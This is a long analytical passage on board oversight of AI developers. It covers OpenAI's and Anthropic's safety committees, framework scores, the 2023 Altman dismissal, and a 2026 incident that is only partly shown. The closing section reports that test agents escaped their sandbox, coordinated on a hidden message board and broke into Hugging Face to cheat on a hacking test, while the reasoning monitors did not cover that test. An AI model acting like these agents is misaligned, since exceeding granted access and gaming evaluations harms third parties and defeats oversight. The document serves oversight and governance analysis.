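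Another clause comes closer than any other public commitment by OpenAI or Anthropic to giving directors a right to firsthand knowledge. It requires the for-profit to give the Foundation access, free of charge, to its models, research, tools and employees, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Read literally, the clause would let the committee ask for a login to an unreleased model or a conversation with a particular researcher, and management could not simply refuse.

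The clause has some weaknesses. It does not mention the committee, and it also has to serve the Foundation's charitable work. Nearly all the directors who would settle a dispute are also directors of the for-profit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of the restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that the contract that puts the clause into effect is not public.

Access is also of limited use to part-time directors who have no staff to follow up on what they learn. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Calvin is also one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, which found no public evidence ten months later that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit. Taylor, who chairs both boards,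 testified in 2026 that the for-profit is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research staff, so his testimony does not prove that directors have no help, but it suggests that they get most of their help from the for-profit's employees.

It is not publicly known exactly which decisions must go to the committee. The California agreement connects safety and security issues with "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members, which Not For Private Gain treats as a definition. If it is one, it is circular. Anything the committee takes up counts as a safety matter, but the definition doesn't specify what managers must bring to the committee. The September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers might settle this, but OpenAI had not released it by September 2026.

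OpenAI's safety framework also gives little information about what directors see. It was last updated in April 2025, so it describes neither the committee's move to the Foundation nor its power to halt a release. It assigns the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, to determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, so the committee probably starts from that group's judgement.

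### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and evaluated frontier models for the US government. He was also an early member of Anthropic's trust, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* noted in 2023. He will keep his government post but will not work there on matters concerning OpenAI or on any model evaluations.

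The committee has at least two members, Kolter and Christiano, who could read raw test results and judge whether the testers had tried hard enough, which is expertise few boards in any industry have. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the for-profit's board, though the Foundation did not say whether he gets the same information as Kolter. His appointment appears to meet another of the attorneys general's conditions, that a second director should serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026.

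In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He described these figures as his subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

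This is sensible advice for interpreting his own appointment. A better-qualified committee is more likely to notice a problem in the material it receives, but outsiders cannot see that material, and directors normally have to keep company information confidential. If Christiano says nothing critical in public over the next year, he may have found nothing wrong, raised his objections in private, or never received the relevant results.

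### Who oversees Anthropic

Anthropic divides oversight between a board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees include Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. In 2023 the trust elected one of five directors. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Anthropic listed the other directors as Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.

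The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can elect and remove its own directors, and they would have to carry out any dismissal. A worried trustee therefore has to persuade directors or replace them, and needs good information to do either.

In April 2026 Anthropic changed its safety framework to require regular briefings for the trust on model training, tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and risk analyses. The framework promises the board no equivalent briefings, so on paper the trustees have a clearer claim than directors do to hear about training. Trustees also get information informally. Cory Weinberg of The Information reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. If that is right, they hear management's account alongside the directors,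 which is useful but gives them no separate check on it.

When Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026, it disclosed that its board has a safety and risk committee. The members are Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters story carried by the broadcaster KSL. Neither is known for AI research. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to deciding whether the evidence of safety is good enough to put a product on the market, but he would still depend on others to judge whether a particular AI test was any good.

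Reuters did not report what the committee receives, whether it can hire its own advisers, or whether it can hold up a release. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework does not mention the committee. The committee may have powers like those of OpenAI's, or it may only review what management sends to the whole board.

### When Anthropic's directors hear about a decision

The main document that directors receive on safety is the Risk Report. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and write a draft. Other employees criticise it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or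 release can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the Risk Report and the internal criticism to both the board and the trust.

Sending directors the criticism along with the report is an unusual practice and a good one, because they can then ask why the executives overruled a particular researcher. It works only if employees write down their real objections even though they know the chief executive will read them.

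However, directors hear about the decision too late to shape it. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so it can release a model between reports. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it deploys the model, but it does not have to send this to directors beforehand. For a model used only by its own staff, the company has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. These rules do at least cover internal use, which OpenAI's description of its committee's work does not mention.

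The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report, along with the executives, only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors already offer something similar. The requirement involves directors when commercial pressure is probably strongest, but the executives who made the argument are also the people most likely to judge whether it played a major role.

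The trust can get information from outside the company's reporting line by requesting an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. A review is compulsory only if the report's public version omits important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could greatly accelerate AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a very high bar. Reviewers receive an almost complete report within a week of the directors receiving it, and have 30 days to comment publicly. They judge the report's reasoning and evidence, and can ask some follow-up questions. Trustees who request a review will therefore learn whether management's written case is sound, but may not find out about information that management left out.

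Directors also get information from employees' complaints. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports, whether or not the company found them justified. The board must hear promptly about any justified complaint that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. This rule matters because in other cases the officer may be investigating a decision they approved.

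The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. Directors therefore set the rules and mostly learn afterwards how executives applied them. They can still stop a release, because the board has authority over the executives and can dismiss them. But they would have to overrule a decision, whereas OpenAI's committee can withhold approval. Overruling is harder for directors with a few hours a week, because they have to spot the problem, agree on it and act before the launch.

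### The founders' share of the votes

Anthropic's listing plans also affect how freely its directors can ask awkward questions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that the seven co-founders will jointly control a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one other director. The trust elects the other four.

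The trust's directors can outvote the rest of the board, and the founders cannot remove them in an ordinary stockholder vote. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for the newsletter thezvi, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If he is right about the votes, the people these directors supervise could, with enough support from their staff, overrule the trust that the directors answer to.

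Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and a chair usually has a large say in the agenda. Because the trust controls a majority of seats, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to give her a seat on that committee. The trust exists to protect directors' independence, but its control of the board has allowed an executive to help choose directors. Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, is the lead independent director. Someone in that role can typically convene the outside directors without executives present, and they could use those meetings to compare what they had heard.

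### What twelve safety frameworks commit boards to

Comparing other developers is harder because they write so little about directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scores 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions a practice, 25% means it gives sparse detail, and 90% means it covers the practice comprehensively. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher made a first pass over the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

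The table shows the six best-known American and British developers, along with Naver, a South Korean internet company.

| Developer | Whole framework | Risk governance | Board-level oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less |
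| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 10% or less |

Naver's framework gets a high mark for board oversight, matching OpenAI's, but it is among the weakest overall and scores 8% for risk treatment, the part that covers safeguards. A company can score well by writing down that a board committee oversees risk, even if it has little risk management for the committee to oversee. The researchers did not assess whether a process was well designed.

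The method also produces some odd rankings. It puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which assessed more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Companies can also fail to keep their commitments. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored low, and their frameworks include little about what directors receive or whether they can stop a release. Internal rules may cover some of this. All four also develop AI within large businesses that sell other things, so their boards have to divide their attention. A director of Alphabet, Google's parent, oversees advertising and cloud computing as well as Google DeepMind's models.

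Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta, as Weinberg noted, so he can replace any director who presses him for something he doesn't want to give. Elon Musk has shares with extra votes in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Directors at either company still have a legal right to demand records, but they have less reason to expect to keep their seats afterwards.

Some of the scores are now out of date. The researchers assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The trust gained its right to request external reviews after that. The safety and risk committee would not raise Anthropic's score unless the company wrote it into the framework, because the study covers only the frameworks. OpenAI's 90% is based on a framework that had not changed by September 2026, although the committee it relies on had moved to another organisation and gained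 a written power to halt releases.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the older framework. The new document deals largely with publicly released models and says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older one commits it to working with outside testers. Anthropic also has a separate document for SB 53 and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary.

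This split matters for directors because Delaware's oversight duty is strongest where a company could be breaking the law. OpenAI's directors therefore have a stronger legal reason to check compliance with the narrower document than with the one that covers internal use. Anthropic's directors have a stronger legal reason to check compliance with its SB 53 document than with the policy in which Anthropic promises them Risk Reports and news of complaints.

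### Internal audit that reports to the board

Seven of the twelve frameworks score 0% on involving internal auditors. The 2023 paper *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* applies to AI developers an arrangement already common in banks and other large companies, which divides risk management into three lines. The researchers and product teams who build a model would be responsible for its risks day to day. A safety or risk team would set the rules and monitor compliance. Internal auditors would check the work of both and report their findings to the board.

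Auditors could choose a release from the previous year and compare the original test logs, and staff messages about them, with the paper that directors saw. If the paper left out a failed test, the auditors would find the gap and tell the directors. Directors have no other routine source for this check, because everyone else who informs them either wrote the paper or read it.

Internal audit depends on its reporting line. In companies that do it well, a committee of directors approves the audit plan and budget and has a say in hiring and dismissing the head of audit. Auditors need skill as well as independence. Those who cannot tell a serious attempt to bring out a dangerous ability from a half-hearted one would end up checking only that the right forms exist, and few people can tell the difference.

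Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were right, and the policy does not require the company to send it to the board. OpenAI's agreement with California requires its for-profit arm to set up an audit and risk committee of only independent directors. An internal audit team could naturally report to that committee. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the committee existed.

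### Whether directors use their rights

A formal right may be used every week or never. In November 2025 O'Brien asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one. Kolter would not say, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. He said the committee could "request delays", which sounds milder than the power to halt a release in the agreement California had signed days earlier.

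The answer came six months later, when Kolter testified in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data had ended up delaying a model. He reported no pushback from the company. This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, and that it asks for material beyond what managers first send. The information became public only because of the lawsuit, since nothing in OpenAI's agreements would have required the company to disclose it. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, or why.

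There is even less evidence of what directors have seen for themselves. None of the policies, agreements and announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic mentions a director visiting a research team, trying out a model before release, or talking to staff without managers present. The closest is OpenAI's description of its committee's "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams, which could mean private conversations with researchers whom Kolter picked himself or a slide presentation with an executive in the room. Directors may well do some of these things without announcing them, since a company has little reason to publicise a meeting that works best when staff believe it is private.

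## What OpenAI's directors knew in 2022 and 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with directors. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Because of later interviews, a law firm's review and a jury trial, outsiders know more about what these directors heard than about what directors at any other AI company have heard. Much of the detail comes from people who wanted Altman removed, and he denies that he was dishonest.

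### Who was on the board

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a profit-making subsidiary. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. Shivon Zilis, who works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink, had already left the board.

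The independent directors spent little time at the company. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley there about as often as there were board meetings, and that he did not think Toner came to every meeting in person. Toner described Altman as the board's main source of information about the company. D'Angelo had a little more information because Quora's chatbot, Poe, ran on models from OpenAI and its competitors.

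Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had negotiated much closer access. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft won the right to place up to ten employees inside OpenAI in 2021, and up to twenty in 2023. Their job was to help Microsoft use the technology, and nobody has suggested that they checked on safety for the board. Still, Microsoft could have had more employees on site than OpenAI had independent directors.

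Seeing a model firsthand seems to have affected at least one director. Toner testified that managers demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022, months before its release, and that D'Angelo became much more engaged afterwards because the technology was advancing. This is Toner's impression of a colleague, and managers ran the demonstration, but it helps explain why D'Angelo was the director who later asked the most awkward question in this account.

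Directors also knew about some sensitive research. In late 2023 the press reported that a letter from employees about a breakthrough called Q* had led to Altman's dismissal. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner called this totally false and said that the board already knew about the research. She and McCauley complained instead about releases, safety reviews and Altman's own interests.

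### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that the board got no advance notice and learned of the release on Twitter. She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. She added that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

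Two other directors support Toner's account. McCauley agreed in her deposition that Altman's failure to tell the board about the release contributed to his dismissal. Zilis testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and Musk was suing OpenAI, so her testimony calls for some caution, but it matches what Toner had said two years earlier.

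It is harder to determine why managers did not tell directors about the ChatGPT launch. ChatGPT was a chat interface for a type of model that OpenAI already sold to developers, and the company presented it as a research preview, so managers might honestly have thought the launch too minor to mention. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, a blog post whose author asked for clarification of the podcast, reports that Altman withheld information about the launch but did not lie about it.

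Toner has offered two explanations. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, she said the episode illustrated how fast AI companies make decisions under competitive pressure. At the trial, she said it had led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. Both may be true. Requiring managers to tell the board about every release would largely fix the problem if haste was the cause, but would do much less if the chief executive preferred not to be supervised.

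In 2022 managers might not even have counted ChatGPT among the "major" releases on which OpenAI's leaders now brief the SSC.

### What directors heard about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran an internal group called the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release and was separate from the board of directors. In the deposition that Heath quotes, a lawyer asked McCauley about six incidents that might have led to the dismissal, and she agreed that each had played a part. Three involved the Deployment Safety Board. The lawyer supplied most of the details in the questions, and McCauley mostly answered yes, so her testimony is better evidence of what worried directors than of exactly what happened.

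In one incident, Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. McCauley confirmed that this was a factor. The implication is that the safety board had not approved all three, but the exchange does not show which ones lacked approval or whether Altman knew.

McCauley agreed that Altman had failed to disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without the joint review. The news article *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also treats the Indian deployment as a warning sign for the board. A director who had received a list of every GPT-4 deployment and its review date would have noticed the missing review without any technical knowledge.

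Toner complained more broadly that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, directors could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

Under oath, Altman replied in general terms, rejecting testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). OpenAI relies on a law firm's finding that the board did not dismiss him over product safety. Neither response establishes whether the three enhancements had approval.

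The remaining incident, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, has the best evidence because Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer, has testified about her direct dealings with Altman. According to Peters in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati said under oath that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She then asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, but his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model through the review to be safe.

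By Murati's account, the review took place because she checked with Kwon whether he had given the advice Altman attributed to him. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon's advice may have been less clear than either of them remembered. Murati testified that Altman was not telling the truth, but she also described her criticism of him as entirely about management.

Even with better information about approvals, directors would have had only limited evidence of whether a model was safe. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy, said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

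### The startup fund and the director who asked about it

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Toner testified that other founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured and whether it created conflicts of interest. He emailed the board and perhaps some executives to find out. Directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund.

Toner said directors worried that OpenAI was giving the fund's companies engineering help whose benefits might not return to OpenAI's investors, and that Altman had presented himself as an independent director without mentioning the fund. OpenAI has said it put the fund in Altman's name temporarily, to get it started quickly. How serious this was depends largely on whether Altman stood to make money from the fund or only held it on paper. Toner referred to his "financial stake", but OpenAI did not acknowledge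 one in its explanation. Either way, directors learned who owned the fund from a chance conversation outside the company.

By then D'Angelo had already faced pressure to leave. In April 2023, Toner testified, Altman emailed directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large because of Poe. The board had earlier agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own frontier models would disqualify a director, and Quora was not training any. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was causing communication difficulties inside OpenAI.

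Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove someone who had begun supervising them more actively. But Brockman's explanation deserves some weight, since staff may well struggle to say no to a customer who can dismiss their boss. Being a customer also gave D'Angelo contact with the company that did not go through the chief executive. Such contact is useful to a director, though managers dislike being bypassed.

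According to Toner, Altman agreed to raise the communication problem with D'Angelo, but she later found out that Altman had never tried to solve it and had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor.

The board was also trying to recruit a director with expertise in AI safety. Candidates included Paul Christiano, who joined the board nearly three years later. Toner testified that Altman stalled, generally proposed people with commercial startup experience instead, and contributed significantly to the deadlock. Wanting commercial experience was reasonable in a company growing that fast, but throughout 2023 the independent directors had no colleague who could judge safety evidence without relying on staff.

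### Sutskever's memo

In the autumn of 2023, senior staff began to raise concerns about Altman. Toner testified that this started when Sutskever reached out with serious concerns. She told The TED AI Show that in October two executives described experiences they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They said they could not trust Altman and did not think he would change, and they supported this with screenshots. She added that they had since tried to minimise what they said.

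Sutskever testified that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him to collect the evidence in writing. He sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He began it by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

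The memo gave the directors information that had not come through Altman, but it was still secondhand. Sutskever had chosen what went into it, and most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Screenshots are better evidence than a summary because directors can read what someone actually wrote, but these directors saw only the messages that Murati had kept and Sutskever had included, and they had no way of knowing the context.

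Sutskever was also not neutral. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. None of this makes the memo wrong. People who see a chief executive's conduct up close usually have grievances and interests of their own, so a board that waited for a disinterested insider would probably never hear from one.

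The directors could have checked the memo's claims. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took Sutskever through the memo and asked whom he had spoken to. The section on GPT-4 Turbo accused Altman of lying about Kwon's opinion, but Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He had repeated Murati's account of why Altman left an earlier job at the startup investor Y Combinator. Murati had heard it from the executive Brad Lightcap, whom Sutskever had not asked. Nor had Sutskever asked Brockman about a claim that another company had fired Brockman. He said that he fully believed Murati and that checking had not occurred to him.

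In his memo, Sutskever suggested that directors talk to two other staff members, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had, and recalled no discussion among directors about interviewing the people named as witnesses. Because he was on the board, this is fairly strong evidence that it had no organised plan to check the memo, though an individual director could still have called one of them.

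Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but he described secondhand knowledge as an invitation to investigate further. He also said the facts he had learned since had not changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo matter.

To the extent that Sutskever was passing on Murati's evidence, the directors had fewer independent sources than they may have thought, as in the earlier example where the same manager controls both the report and the visit. But they could compare that evidence with their own experiences of Altman, which Toner said went back years.

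### The cost of secrecy

Toner said the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman (D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and herself) told almost nobody beforehand except their lawyers. They expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board if he got any hint of the plan. If they were right, they could not hold a normal inquiry, with interviews across the company and a chance for Altman to respond. It would have been very hard to test the evidence properly while keeping the plan secret.

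The directors then gave the public little explanation. The announcement gave no example of Altman's lack of candour. Toner could not say much during an internal investigation, and first described specific incidents in public about six months after the announcement. She told The Cognitive Revolution that she is still bound by confidentiality as a former director, and that what she has held back would not change the overall picture.

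After the decision, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and many OpenAI employees threatened to follow him. TIME describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares in the company. On November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever had changed sides by then because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo, also wanted Altman back. She testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been transparent about the dismissal. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Toner's retort that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and didn't realise that she was the wind. Whether or not that was fair, the directors had relied on a witness who had not agreed to support them publicly.

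Toner gave other reasons for the staff revolt. She said employees heard they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company, and some were about to make a lot of money from a share sale. She also said people who had had bad experiences with Altman feared retaliation if he came back. Sutskever blamed the process, which he said was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

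### The WilmerHale review

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a special committee to investigate. In December 2023 it hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the former board's advisers and other witnesses. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report.

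WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, and that directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. The firm also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond. It found that the board had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

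Both sides could cite the review. Directors could point out that it treated their stated reasons as their real ones. Taylor told reporters that it had concluded they acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Altman regained his board seat, and the special committee expressed full confidence in him and Brockman.

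The finding that has caused the most confusion is that the board's decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This is consistent with Toner and McCauley's complaints about safety reviews if the directors were worried that they could not believe what Altman told them about how OpenAI checked its models, rather than that a particular model was dangerous. For a board that oversees safety, being unable to believe those statements is at least as serious a concern. The published summary does not settle whether Altman's statements about the safety reviews were true.

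Because the full report is secret, outsiders cannot weigh WilmerHale's evidence. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the aftermath. McCauley doubted that Taylor, who commissioned the report with Summers, could be impartial towards Altman. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and McCauley recalled that Taylor may have raised his own long connection with Altman as a concern. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers.

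OpenAI also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees. It formed the Safety and Security Committee two months later. A hotline might have brought some of the executives' concerns to directors sooner, but two of the most senior people in the company were so frightened that they might not have trusted it.

### What the trial added

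Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The trial strengthened the record of the former directors' complaints mainly because witnesses repeated them under oath and opposing lawyers questioned them. The public already had Toner's podcast interview and anonymous accounts in the press. The trial added Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, McCauley's list of incidents, and Sutskever's admissions about what he had not checked.

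The witnesses had interests to protect, and Altman had the most to lose. Musk owns a competitor to OpenAI, and his lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes. Murati and Sutskever both run their own AI companies. But Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which makes his criticism of Altman harder to dismiss as a rival's.

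The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed the lawsuit too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on these disputes, including whether Altman had misled his board.

In November 2026 Toner told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that she would of course vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, as Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports. Asked whether Altman is trustworthy, she said her view was clear, but that the world is in bad shape if its hopes depend on any one person being trustworthy. She argued for different structures that involve more people and perspectives. In 2024 she and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that self-regulation would be unenforceable without outside oversight, especially under the pressure of huge profits.

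### Whether direct knowledge would have helped

Records or a short conversation could probably have settled most of these disputes at the time. The Deployment Safety Board must have known which enhancements it had approved, and Kwon knew what he had said about GPT-4 Turbo. Murati was the one who checked a claim with its source, and she found the discrepancy by asking Kwon one question. By her account, the model went through the review as a result.

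Murati knew whom to ask, Kwon had reason to answer her, and she could order the review herself. An independent director lacks these advantages and might not even have known that there was a claim to check. But access to the company helps directors only if they use it to check the particular claim in doubt. Sutskever worked there every day, sat on the board and led its research, yet he believed he knew what had happened with GPT-4 Turbo when he had only heard about it.

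The allegation about the ChatGPT launch is the best supported, since three former directors have sworn to it. Their testimony establishes that the board of a leading AI developer could learn of a very consequential release from social media. The episode doesn't help much in comparing what directors learn from reports with what they learn firsthand, because they had neither reports nor firsthand knowledge of the launch. As far as the testimony shows, the independent directors also didn't try anything like reading the safety board's records themselves, so we can't tell how much more they would have learned.

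One case also can't show how common such failures are. Outsiders know about this one because the directors acted on their suspicions, the company nearly collapsed, and a wealthy competitor sued. Directors rarely testify about what they were told if managers keep them well informed or if they never notice what they are missing.

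## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's safety committee

The disputes of 2022 and 2023 were about what OpenAI's chief executive told directors. In the company's security incident in the summer of 2026, the important information seems to have stayed with staff well below the chief executive. They had seen warning signs that the leaders handling security incidents did not know about. OpenAI has since published an account of the incident with dates, so outsiders can follow a safety finding from the people who first saw it and look for when it reached a director.

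### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it ran them with some safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, meaning they worked through the test on their own using software tools. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got online, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with more safeguards, did some of it.

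OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

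The research model would not obviously have come before the SSC, because it was a prototype that only a few staff used, not a major release.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. It covered many of the largest training runs and most internal coding work but not these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A director who asked in June which tests lacked this software might have found the gap without knowing anything about hacking.

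### Who knew, and when

The table combines the technical report with OpenAI's public statements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI | Public evidence that directors knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of this, and saw an agent using a message board | None known |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents in a hacking test, which were using a message board | Responders; on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | None known |
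| July 5 | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system | Responders and the leaders in charge of them, though the leaders did not know about the message board | None known |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed | Not stated | None known |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's account shows | None known |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data | None known |
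| July 19 | An alert exposed more agent activity inside OpenAI | Responders, who began stopping the tests | None known |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face | Responders; teams reported regularly to executives during the response | None known |
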